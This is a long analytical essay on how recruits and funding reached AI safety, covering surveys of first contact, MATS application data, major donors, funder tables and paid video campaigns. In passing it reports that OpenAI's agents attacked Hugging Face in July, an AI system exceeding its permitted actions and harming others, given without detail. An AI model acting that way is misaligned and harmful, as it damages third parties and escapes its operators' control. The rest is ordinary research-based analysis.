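The most detailed attempt to find this out was an Open Philanthropy survey in the autumn of 2020. It questioned 217 people, most of whom were doing or considering work to improve humanity's long-term future. AI safety is a large part of that work, but it also includes preventing pandemics, among other subjects. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, sent most of the invitations to people the foundation or its advisers expected to do unusual amounts of good.

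Respondents described in their own words how they first heard of effective altruism or related ideas. The related ideas were mostly rationalist writing and Bostrom's work on existential risk, and occasionally Kurzweil's futurism. Rose read every answer and labelled it by where the person first heard of the ideas. About 15 per cent of answers needed more than one label, because the person could not say which source came first or had found several at about the same time.

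Personal contact was the most common source: for roughly a quarter of respondents, a friend, partner or relative did much of the introducing. Another person played at least a small role in 79 of the 217 cases, or 36 per cent. No one person introduced more than two respondents, so these recruits came through many ordinary relationships rather than a few especially effective recruiters.

The gap between a quarter and 36 per cent comes partly from how Rose treated recommendations. If a friend casually mentioned *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and the respondent loved it and went on to spend months on LessWrong, Rose credited the novel, because anybody could have recommended it but no other book would have had the same effect. Rose later wondered whether this was consistent, since the labels did not otherwise depend on whether a source was replaceable. Counting every friend's recommendation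 as personal contact would have made the share for popular writing somewhat smaller.

LessWrong and the novel had each introduced a somewhat larger share of this group than of effective altruists in general. Wait But Why, Tim Urban's blog, had introduced half as many respondents as Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. Rose found that surprisingly high for a blog. Some of those readers came through Urban's post about choosing a career, which linked to the 80,000 Hours website, rather than through his essays on superintelligence. That website was the first contact for many others, including four who had searched Google for something about careers that do good. Classes at school or university accounted for 4 per cent, more than either Bostrom's work or Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's blog at the time. All but one of the classes were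 in philosophy.

Half the respondents who gave an age had first heard of the ideas by age 20, and 27 per cent by 18. On average, they thought 16 would have been the best age for them to do so. The median year of first contact was 2015, when Urban published his essays and Yudkowsky finished his novel. The survey is therefore good evidence about the period when a curious student might find these ideas on a blog, but it cannot show how people found them after ChatGPT brought AI into mainstream news.

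### First contact and later influence

The first thing people read about the field is often not what changes their lives. Open Philanthropy also asked respondents to name the four factors that had most increased the good they expected to do. Their 867 answers included conversations, medical school, innate altruism and one respondent's mother. Only about half had a clear connection to effective altruism or anything closely related.

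Respondents then rated 34 named influences, such as organisations, authors and discussion groups. Organisations received 60 to 70 per cent of the credit and written or recorded works 20 to 30 per cent. On a different measure, which also counted conversations with particular people, those people received about 30 per cent and works about 15. Publicity can supply the works but not personal help, such as a colleague's reading of a student's first research proposal.

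Bostrom introduced fewer than 4 per cent of respondents to the ideas, so a survey that asked only about first contact would have made *Superintelligence* look less important than a philosophy class. Yet his works, like Yudkowsky's, scored well on several measures of influence. Many people must have heard about the subject from a friend or a blog and read the book afterwards.

A source can also receive credit for an introduction that would soon have happened anyway. Thirteen respondents said they had found two parts of this community separately, for example LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and learned only later that the two were connected. If one had not existed, they might have arrived through the other. Rose did not ask about this directly and suspects the real number is much higher.

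### The people who never answered

Every respondent had been interested in the field long enough for Open Philanthropy or its advisers to notice them. Rose warns that the results are mainly about success stories. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a process only by the people or things that came through it.

Suppose 10,000 suitable people read a blog post and 20 of them join the field, while 1,000 others hear the same argument from a friend and 20 of them join. In a survey of the 40 recruits, half would name the post and half a friend, although a conversation was ten times as likely to recruit someone. If the post also put off 50 people whom friends would later have persuaded, the field ended up with fewer recruits because of it, and the survey would not show this.

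The data leave out people who were put off, such as a student who met LessWrong through Roko's basilisk and closed the page. There is some sign that this omission is a real problem. Even among people who stayed, organisations and writings associated with the rationalists drew negative responses more often than others did. Respondents reported both disliking these influences and being harmed by them. Some of the same influences also scored highly for the good they had done, so material that attracted one reader strongly may have repelled another. Only a study that started with readers instead of recruits could count the people who were repelled.

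The sample also favours people who joined the field in a particular period. Anyone who heard of AI risk in 2019 had little time to become known to the foundation's advisers by 2020, and Rose deliberately left out many who had joined long before. Most of the influences in the survey therefore probably date from 2015 to 2018. The effect shows in how few respondents, about 2 per cent, had first heard of the ideas on a podcast. The figure was about 7 per cent in Rethink Priorities' survey of effective altruists that year, which included more newcomers.

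### How the routes changed

Rethink Priorities' survey is open to anyone, and about ten times as many people answer it. In 2020, respondents to the two surveys reported broadly similar introductions, most often through personal contact. In *EA Survey 2022*, personal contact accounted for 22.6 per cent of introductions, 80,000 Hours for 13.5 per cent, and books, articles and blog posts for 13.1 per cent. By 2024, personal contact had fallen to 17.9 per cent and 80,000 Hours had risen to 15.8 per cent.

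LessWrong's share changed the most, falling from 39 per cent in 2014 to less than 10 per cent. The forum may still have introduced as many people each year, because the movement had grown and other routes had opened. Podcasts brought in many people around 2020, when Sam Harris interviewed the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and publicly signed a giving pledge. About 60 per cent of people who credited a podcast that year named Harris's.

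Newspapers and magazines hardly appear in the survey answers. In 2024, 65 respondents said an article had introduced them to effective altruism. They most often named a philosophy paper that Peter Singer published in 1972, which came up six times. Three people named a New Yorker profile of MacAskill, and three named stories about Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose fraud had embarrassed the movement. These numbers are small after a decade of press attention. But the question was about effective altruism, so a programmer who read Yudkowsky's article in TIME and went straight to work on AI safety would not have answered it. John Sherman, who now campaigns against extinction from AI, came in through that article, and these surveys can easily miss people like him.

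How organisers advertise a survey also affects its results. When the analysts excluded people who reached the 2024 questionnaire through 80,000 Hours, that organisation's share of first contacts fell from 15.8 to 11.5 per cent. When they excluded people who came through Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's current blog, the blog's share fell from 8.4 to 4.6 per cent. A small source with loyal readers can therefore look almost twice as important as it is if it links to the survey. The order of the leading sources is more reliable than the exact figures.

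The popular sources that do appear in these surveys, such as Yudkowsky's novel, Urban's essays and long podcast interviews, take hours to read or listen to. They may appear because their length gives people time to follow an argument and come to trust the person making it. People may also remember the book but forget the headline that made them curious enough to open it. Both explanations are probably true, and asking people how they first heard of the field can't separate the two effects.

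### Robert Miles's viewers

Robert Miles has been explaining AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. For *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety video creators they watched or liked best. Everyone named Miles first, which surprised Abramovitch because Miles's audience did not seem large enough to explain that result. Three people told him that they worked in AI safety at least partly because of the videos.

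Abramovitch estimates that people have watched Miles's videos for 31.6 million minutes, assuming that a typical viewer watches a third of each one. The video about the Anthropic test, which Drew Spartz retitled to include the word "murder", had 10 million views. It would match Miles's total if viewers watched a little over three minutes on average. There are no reports that it had a comparable effect on careers, but nobody has searched properly for one.

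A small committed audience can recruit more people than a large casual one. If 50,000 viewers follow a series for years and one in 5,000 changes career, the series produces ten recruits. A video with 10 million casual viewers would produce as many if one in a million changed career. The comparison therefore assumes that committed viewers are 200 times as likely to act, and Abramovitch's inquiry supports a large difference but doesn't prove it. He varied his question instead of running a survey, and the people he talked to seem to have been mostly from circles already interested in the subject. He also didn't ask everyone what had brought them into the field, so there may have been others besides the three who credited Miles.

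A rival video maker explained Miles's fame more simply, saying that Miles was the first person to make YouTube videos about AI safety and is one of the few who show their faces. Abramovitch had rated the critic's channels far below Miles's, so the critic had an interest in saying this, but the objection is sensible. Anyone who wanted such videos in 2018 had little else to watch. Miles's viewers have also had years to finish degrees and find jobs, whereas a student who discovered a newer channel in 2025 may still be an undergraduate. Miles's influence is still real, but a new channel of equal quality might not have the same influence because it would lack his early start.

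MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, advertised its summer 2023 programme in a Twitter post and through a mention on Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels. The organisers expected this to bring more applicants of a lower average standard, but MATS reported that it had "yet to see a massive influx" from these sources. Applications were still open at the time, so more may have come later. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that Miles can fill a course by mentioning it. His most committed viewers may already have known about MATS, and a brief mention is very different from the years of explanation that the three people had credited.

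### Applications to training programmes

Applicant counts have an advantage over surveys because they include people who never get into the field. MATS, which places about 120 fellows with mentors in each cohort, has published the number of completed applications for five cohorts in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The figures for women come from the counts in MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* and cover only applicants whose gender it recorded, about six in ten in the latest cohort.

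| MATS cohort | Completed applications | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (summer 2024) | 1,184 | – |
| 7.0 (winter 2024–25) | 878 | 24% |
| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 1,454 | 27% |
| 9.0 (winter 2025–26) | 1,296 | 29% |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 2,210 | 31% |

Summer cohorts attract more people, so we compare applications to MATS with the same season a year earlier. They rose by 23 per cent between the summers of 2024 and 2025, by 48 per cent between the two winters, and by 52 per cent between the summers of 2025 and 2026. Growth picked up at about the time *AI 2027*, its film version and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared. These works may have brought people in, but the growth could also have come from hiring by AI companies, improvements in AI systems, and MATS becoming better known. The counts start too late to measure the effect of ChatGPT or the open letters of 2023.

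They also end too early to cover the events of 2026. The MATS application deadlines were 18 January for the summer cohort and 7 June for the autumn cohort. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and Coxon resigned in September, so neither event could have caused the record number of applications. A jump in the following round would be the first real evidence that these events had led researchers to join the field.

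Some of the growth comes from people reapplying. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. That leaves about 1,640 newcomers, still more than all applicants a year earlier. MATS has not published data on how its applicants first heard about AI safety, which would be the most useful evidence for this section.

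Kidd (2025), in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, put the growth in applications to MATS, a research fellowship, at 70 per cent a year and asked whether AI safety was growing at the same rate. The field was growing more slowly, from 400 to 1,100 full-time equivalents over three years, or about 40 per cent a year. Kidd also relayed that the application rate at BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, was multiplying by 4.7 each year. At that pace 1,000 applications become 22,000 in two years, so it can't last long. It makes sense that an introductory course grows faster than a research fellowship, since somebody who has just watched a film about *AI 2027* is more likely to sign up for a course than to propose a research project.

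MATS has about 2,200 applicants for 120 places, so it accepts roughly one in eighteen. If publicity doubled the number of applicants again, MATS would have to reject most of the extra applicants unless it also found more mentors. The newcomers might still raise the standard of fellows, since MATS (2026) concluded from a review of five cohorts that the quality of its fellows depends more on who applies than on how it chooses among them. In the same review, MATS warns that successful and engaged former fellows are more likely to answer its survey, much as Rose warned about Open Philanthropy's survey.

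### Who the channels reached

Men and women who joined effective altruism often first heard of it in different ways. In the 2022 survey, 18.4 per cent of men had first heard of it through a personal contact, compared with 30.2 per cent of everyone else. Two years later, 9.9 per cent of men and 3.4 per cent of women had first heard of it through Astral Codex Ten. At those rates, men would make up about three quarters of the people the blog introduced even if the movement had equal numbers of men and women. LessWrong had introduced 7.7 per cent of the men and 3.6 per cent of the women, and podcasts 8.3 and 4.4 per cent. The 80,000 Hours website and local groups had introduced a larger share of the women than of the men.

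The pattern is similar by race for some sources. Podcasts had introduced 8.6 per cent of White respondents and 2.9 per cent of others, while 80,000 Hours had introduced 13.4 per cent of White respondents and 22.4 per cent of others.

A field that recruited mainly through rationalist blogs would probably have been more male than one that recruited through careers advice. But these figures don't show that the blogs drove women away. A blog on AI, statistics and psychiatry may have had few female readers, and the women who did read it may have been as likely to join as the men. People also tend to have friends like themselves, so a movement that spreads by word of mouth can keep resembling its first members for a long time, even if many of the women in it joined through friends.

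At MATS, women's share of applicants rose with every cohort, from 24 to 31 per cent. MATS says the share of non-binary applicants grew too, but by its own counts it fell from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent. The gender imbalance does not seem to come from selection. Women were more likely than men to meet the mentors' standard in two of the four cohorts and less likely in the other two, and the differences were small enough to be chance. Most of the imbalance already existed among applicants. Some of it comes from computer science, where many applicants train and men are also a majority, so the channels that carried the idea of AI risk cannot explain all of it.

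It's harder to say whether applicants' education has become more varied. MATS's table mostly shows applicants becoming more formally qualified, although MATS reports that they are slowly becoming less so. Between the summer of 2024 and the winter of 2025–26, the share with only a bachelor's degree fell from 44 to 35 per cent and the share with a doctorate rose from 20 to 28 per cent. The doctoral share then fell to 8 per cent in the latest cohort, but the categories for that cohort add up to only 75 per cent, so a change in the form or the coding is a more likely cause than a sudden loss of applicants with doctorates.

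Elite universities probably narrowed the field more than any blog did. Rose found that university groups received about two thirds to three quarters of the credit that respondents gave to local effective altruism groups. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40 to 55 per cent. Open Philanthropy's advisers may have known more people from those four universities, which would exaggerate the figure. But student organisers there also had money and attention that others lacked, and Rose noted that groups at Princeton and MIT had achieved far less. A student's chance of hearing about AI risk in person depended heavily on where they enrolled.

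Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the field gained freedom by building its own intellectual world outside academia, but may have given up some of academia's strengths. One drawback was that many people with relevant skills never came across the field. In 2022, eight years after Bostrom's best-seller, only 39 per cent of close to 100 AI researchers interviewed had heard of AI alignment. The Potter novel and Wait But Why had reached clever students who liked long arguments on the internet, but had missed most of the people building the technology.

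That has since begun to change, at least in published research. Organisations or funders from the established AI safety community backed five of the nine safety papers that one tracking project counted for 2019, and 150 of the 954 it counted for 2026. Most of the recent papers therefore came from researchers the community had neither employed nor paid, and no survey has asked them where they first heard that AI might be dangerous.

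## Did publicity bring money?

AI safety has had far fewer large donors than recruits, and some of the donors have explained what persuaded them. The evidence that publicity led to a donation is strongest when the donor credits something they read, weaker when only the timing fits, and weakest when the donor knew the recipients before the coverage began. The type of publicity also matters, because reading a specialist blog takes much more effort than reading a headline.

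### Thiel and Tallinn

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was the Singularity Institute's first very rich supporter. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his arrival to between 2004 and 2009, when Tyler Emerson ran the institute. In May 2007, Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* announced that Thiel was backing a $400,000 donation-matching challenge. The post consisted almost entirely of a message from a reader called Tyler, very probably Emerson. Thiel had already committed his money, so the post could only have attracted other donors.

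The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists the Thiel Foundation's lifetime gifts as $1,627,000 on its *Top Contributors* page. It is less clear what Thiel thought he was funding. A speaker's biography at SMU, a university in Dallas, says he funded the institute's "artificial intelligence research", which makes it sound like a laboratory. According to an abstract of Hagey (2025), a Wired article about Thiel and Yudkowsky, Thiel believed that technology was stagnating, so he may have been more interested in the promise of superintelligence than in its dangers.

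Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, said in a conversation at the effective altruism conference EA Global in 2018 that his concern began with Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong. The posts introduced him to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Tallinn then checked the institute's arguments for flaws, as a programmer checks code for bugs, and found them solid. In the winter of 2010–11, he and another entrepreneur, Edwin Evans, offered to match donations to the institute up to $125,000. Tallinn explained in a statement, which a member posted on LessWrong, that no organisation on his side of the planet took the problem as seriously.

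Tallinn is the clearest case of a donor brought in by public writing, because he himself credits it for his gifts. But he had read long arguments on a blog with a small audience, and he checked them before he gave. MIRI credits him with $1,631,447, almost the same as Thiel, though Tallinn's total includes matching funds that his gifts attracted. MIRI received another $3.4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn has financed since 2019.

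Tallinn also used his reputation to get other people to listen. He says the philosopher Huw Price wrote in the New York Times that he had heard the arguments many times, but took them seriously only when someone known for practical software work did. Tallinn and Price founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees. According to his biography in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020* (2020), Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Yudkowsky's posts therefore indirectly helped create the institute, which received the field's most famous gift.

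### Musk's ten million dollars

In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The organisers kept reporters out so that people would speak freely. Many AI researchers then signed an open letter calling for work on making AI reliable and beneficial, and on 15 January the institute announced that Elon Musk was giving it $10 million. Hawking's warning to the BBC had made headlines the month before, so a newspaper reader could easily have concluded that alarm in the press had led to the gift.

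Musk's interest was older than that. He had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in January 2014, and that June he told CNBC that he had wanted to keep an eye on AI, which he thought might be dangerous. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Musk recommended that August, may have strengthened his concern but cannot have started it. According to an announcement by the Cambridge centre, CSER (2015), he was one of its advisers and had taken part in the Puerto Rico conference. The reason he gave for his donation, in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), was that leading AI researchers said safety was important and he agreed.

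Musk had thus met the people involved before the January headlines appeared, which is strong evidence that those headlines did not prompt his gift. Only the timing links the gift to Bostrom's book. The open letter is the one public text that fits his own explanation, but he had just spent time with many of its signatories in person. The gift's effect on the press is much easier to see. A week later, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) listed coverage in eight outlets, from TechCrunch to the Christian Science Monitor.

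Open Philanthropy had also known the arguments for years. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later led the foundation, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute and advised against donating to it. In March 2015 the foundation named AI risk a priority. Its page about the grant gives an unusually detailed account of what happened next.

The Future of Life Institute invited proposals for about $6 million of Musk's money and received nearly 300. Open Philanthropy's staff read applications from the first round with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the foundation and now the head of Anthropic. They decided that $6 million would leave promising research unfunded, and around May they told the institute to expect at least $1 million more. After attending the selection panel's meeting in late June, they settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel considered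 among the strongest.

This money also solved a problem with the terms of Musk's gift, which required the institute to spend $2 million in each of three years. If the panel had chosen ten one-year projects at $200,000 each, they would have used up the first year's money and left $4 million that could not go to any of them. Open Philanthropy could pay for short projects, and many applicants agreed to spread their work over a longer period.

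The foundation therefore based its decision on the quality of the proposals. It mentioned public attention mainly as a risk that might lead to counterproductive regulation. It also thought the institute was taking a risk by handling so much press coverage without a public relations professional.

The 37 winning projects included research at Berkeley and Oxford on how machines could learn what people want, a MIRI project on superintelligence, and a study of AI's economic effects. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reported a £1 million grant for work at the two universities and credited both donors. The Oxford Martin School's news story *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* gave the impression that the 37 projects would use up all $10 million, but Musk's share of that round was about $6 million. Despite the headline, most of the research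 had little to do with evil machines. One project, for example, was about getting AI systems to explain their decisions.

Publicity may have affected applicants more than donors, since an academic who had never met Musk could read about the money in Wired. Open Philanthropy thought that the call for proposals would have been very unlikely to fund the additional projects without its grant, but that some of them would have been fairly likely to find money elsewhere.

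MIRI's summer appeal also raised $631,957 from 263 donors, more than any earlier drive (Soares, 2015). Bostrom's book and the winter's headlines may have led people to give, but the timing fits equally well if supporters were encouraged by the grants, or if MIRI asked for more because it was hiring.

### Britain's taskforce

On 13 March 2023, the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind programs such as ChatGPT. The open letter calling for a pause appeared nine days later, and on 24 April the government gave the taskforce £100 million. Ministers talked about British capability and better public services as well as safety. The government had decided to create the taskforce before the letter appeared, and the success of ChatGPT is enough to explain that decision.

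The warnings probably had more effect on what the taskforce did with its money. In June ministers chose Ian Hogarth to lead it, two months after the Financial Times had published his essay on "God-like AI". By September they had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it was concentrating on the dangers of the most capable systems. In November it became the AI Safety Institute. Private contact is a rival explanation here too, because Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before they signed the extinction statement.

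### Money for building AI

Writers who warned about superintelligence also told readers it was possible and might come soon, and some people with money or ambition decided to build it.

Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, met Thiel at the Singularity Summit and won his backing, according to an entry in LittleSis, a database of powerful people and their connections. The abstract of Hagey's article says that Yudkowsky helped connect the company with Thiel. The Summit was a public event, but Hassabis needed it for an introduction to an investor. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about *The Infinity Machine*, a book on Hassabis and DeepMind, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the idea was unpopular, and by late 2012 he had stopped because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. If this account is right, wider publicity would have made Thiel less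 willing to invest.

OpenAI's founders left a clearer record of their reasons. In May 2015, three months after praising *Superintelligence* on his blog, Altman emailed Musk that stopping the development of AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The email later came out in their lawsuit. This makes Transformer's claim that Bostrom's book partly motivated OpenAI's founding believable, but it also shows a fear of Google that Altman could have had without the book. According to the abstract of Hagey's article, private conversations between Altman and Thiel about DeepMind's progress also contributed. OpenAI later put Musk's donations at less than $45 million, which could still be several times what he had given the Future of Life Institute for safety research.

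In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (quoted in full in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. Altman credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, with helping DeepMind get funding when the subject was barely respectable, and with being "critical in the decision to start openai". As a co-founder, Altman had first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's beginnings. But he was also teasing a man who had accused companies like his of endangering humanity, and he had reason to exaggerate. He didn't say whether Yudkowsky's influence came through essays, conferences or conversation.

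One reply is that these companies would have arisen anyway. DeepMind's founders already wanted to build general AI when they approached Thiel. The breakthrough that made neural networks profitable came from Hinton's group in Toronto in 2012, without any contribution from the Singularity Institute. Google, Facebook and Baidu all had large AI laboratories by 2014. With so much money in the field, somebody would probably have aimed at general AI soon.

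The argument that AI was coming anyway is a good answer to the claim that the warnings created advanced AI, but a weaker answer to the claim that they sped it up, because DeepMind needed money in 2010, when few investors took the idea seriously. Even a short delay might have changed which company led the field, and without DeepMind's progress Altman and Musk would have had less reason to found a rival. In his email, Altman had already argued that since AI was coming anyway, he might as well build it. Each founder who reasons this way gives the next one more reason to do the same. Some people in AI safety still count the result as a gain, because they prefer laboratories led by people who have at least thought about the danger.

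Donors who cared about safety also deliberately funded AI companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI. In a comment on *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the foundation had wanted a board seat and a relationship with the company, and did not think OpenAI especially needed the money. He thought it was quite likely the best grant the foundation had ever made. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the foundation's main donor, later became early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Tallinn had previously been an investor and director at DeepMind.

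### Where the money comes from now

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. The field's actual spending is growing more slowly than these totals because some commitments cover more than one year. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt is chief scientist, will receive more than $70 million over two years.

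Manifund is a website where donors can fund projects directly. Its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for thirteen funders as of 1 November 2026. Manifund's 2025 figure is higher because it counts Coefficient's grants differently.

| Funder | Donated in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
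| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
| Sum | about $566 million | about $1,852 million |

Total funding seems to have roughly tripled in a year, though the sums count some money twice because funders give to one another, and several entries are best guesses. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, had not published a list of its AI grants by November.

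A rise in public concern can't explain this, because Pew's measure of concern about AI was no higher in 2026 than in 2023, while Coefficient's commitments rose about sixfold in the last two of those years. The head of Coefficient's AI and biosecurity grants gives other reasons, including rapid technical progress, AI agents that write software, the revenue of AI companies, and personal experience of using AI. The foundation also expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready for their money. Press coverage is not among the reasons given. Donors may not notice everything that influences them, and someone inviting applications for money has reason to stress urgency, but the dates support this account.

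The post appeared on 9 September, the day after Coxon announced his resignation, but the record commitments came in August, before his thread. Coefficient's staff had already sped up their decisions in the spring. The Hugging Face attack in July is a more plausible influence on the August grants, although Coefficient does not name it as a reason.

Other donors made pledges in the weeks after Coxon's thread. On 14 September the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, but his foundation had been funding AI safety work since 2023. The next day Mercor, a company that connects AI developers with human experts, committed $5 million to safety research. In October Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years. Only timing connects the two companies' pledges to the publicity, and the summer's incidents and the prospect of regulation may also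 have influenced them. A few weeks may also be too short to judge by. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which draws on 323 dated events since 2005, found that money and researchers' attention rarely arrive together and often come years apart.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, so the open letters of 2023 were followed by only a modest rise that didn't last. The total jumped to $64 million in 2026, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor. Of the $63.1 million recommended in that year's main round, Tallinn is paying $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29 million. Without Moskovitz, the fund would have stayed at about its 2025 level. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, also provide most of Coefficient's money, so one couple accounts for a large part of the field's growth.

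Ordinary donors contribute very little. Coefficient seeks donors who can give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview opens its private funds only to those giving over $100,000. Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund accept smaller sums, and together they expect to distribute $12 million in 2026, less than 1 per cent of the total. The Transformative AI Fund's predecessor gave away $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, while *AI 2027* and a best-selling book were spreading warnings about AI. That fall is weak evidence of how generous the public is, because the old fund's managers blamed its closure partly on institutional friction. But there is no sign that millions of worried readers and viewers have become an important source of money.

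Technical progress and the wealth of a few donors explain the growth much better than publicity does, though the two are hard to separate because progress makes the donors richer. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic long before it went public. A recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. Recruiters have a motive to sound optimistic, but the number of donors seems to be growing. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that money from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million across all of Coefficient's causes.

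If campaigners for a pause persuaded governments to stop the development of more powerful AI, shares in AI companies would probably fall, shrinking the fortunes that pay for much of the field. Coefficient has tried to keep such financial interests out of its policy work. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, it would donate any equity from its own investments in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. The OpenAI Foundation can't easily do the same, because its money comes from its stake in OpenAI.

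## What paid video campaigns reach and cost

For most of its history, the AI safety community had to wait for editors and film-makers to take an interest in its ideas, while its donors paid for research, think tanks and university groups. Since 2025, several organisations have paid video creators to cover the subject, a change of strategy that The Philadelphia Inquirer described in April 2026. Paid videos should be easier to evaluate than press coverage, because the sponsor knows the cost and the platform counts the views.

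### Paying for an audience

ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, got far more views by paying channels with established audiences than by posting on its own. According to the Inquirer, all the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. A single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of Hank Green's programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. Whether the money was well spent depends on how much ControlAI paid and how many viewers who came for a science programme took in the message.

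ControlAI's leaders would like to advertise on a far larger scale. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour expect $50 million a year to cover about two billion advertising impressions and work with lawmakers in many countries. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) They assume that a person has to see a message seven to ten times to remember it. At ten times each, two billion impressions could get 200 million people to remember one message, or 50 million people to remember four, if the advertisements reached everyone equally often.

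The Future of Life Institute funds creators directly. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects, and it said on its application form that it planned to spend $100,000 a month. That would be $1.2 million a year, about a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. According to its *Digital Media Accelerator* page, the institute is looking for people who already have a following and will keep returning to the subject. The page's examples include a daily news account on TikTok and a short series on jobs by an education channel.

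The Frame Fellowship in San Francisco both pays and trains creators. Its founders are Austin Chen, of the funding website Manifund, and Akshyae Singh, who had turned down a consulting job after reading *AI 2027*. The first call for applicants, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered flights, housing, meals and a stipend for eight weeks. Fellows had to devote 60 per cent of their output in that time to AI's effects on society, and a video about automation at work counted as much as one about extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posted mainly about jobs to an audience that was about 70 per cent women.

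More than 150 people applied for the first cohort, which ran from January to March 2026, and 11 got in. Singh (2026) reports in *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* that the 11 participants made more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views. That averages about 27,000 views per piece, though a few popular videos probably account for much of the total. A second cohort of 14 began a ten-week programme in September.

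That July, nearly 60 creators lived rent-free for a month at a conference centre in Berkeley. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid part of the cost. To stay, the creators had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, on any subject. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that most of them never had a hit. One creator's video passed 6 million views, but it defended AI against misinformation about how much water data centres use. An organiser hoped that the camp would at least get more views per dollar than advertising.

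However, views are a poor unit for comparing posts with films. Jacob Coxon's resignation posts passed 100 million views within days, as Fortune (2026) reported, and he had no sponsor. If each view lasted ten seconds, people spent about 17 million minutes on the posts. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reported in December 2025 that its film of *AI 2027* had 8.9 million views and that people had watched it for 1.4 million hours, or 84 million minutes.

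### Minutes per dollar

In September 2025, Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a way to compare channels by the attention they got for their money. They multiply the minutes people spent watching by three weights for quality, and divide by the cost:

**score = (views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × agreement) ÷ cost**

The audience weight is 1 for a person chosen at random from the world's population and higher for people with more influence or more useful skills. An audience consisting only of the American president might get a billion. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys something worth knowing, with the average Robert Miles video set at 1. Agreement runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the evaluator wants viewers to hear. An evaluator who most wants people to take up careers in AI safety, and cares half as much about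 a pause, would give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause. Abramovitch includes the value of unpaid work in the cost and subtracts what a channel earns from advertisements and sponsors.

For example, Abramovitch estimated that people had watched Miles's channel for 31.6 million minutes. He put the cost at $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million, which gives 31.6 minutes per dollar. He gave Miles an audience weight of 12. With the other two weights at 1, the score is 31.6 × 12, or about 380.

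The unweighted figure is the one to compare with other ways of buying attention. Abramovitch calculates that a dollar buys about 8 minutes of people watching advertisements on YouTube or during the Super Bowl, excluding the cost of making the advertisement. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar. By his estimate, Miles got three or four times as much attention per dollar as these alternatives. The additional factor of 12 in the weighted figure comes from a judgement about who was watching.

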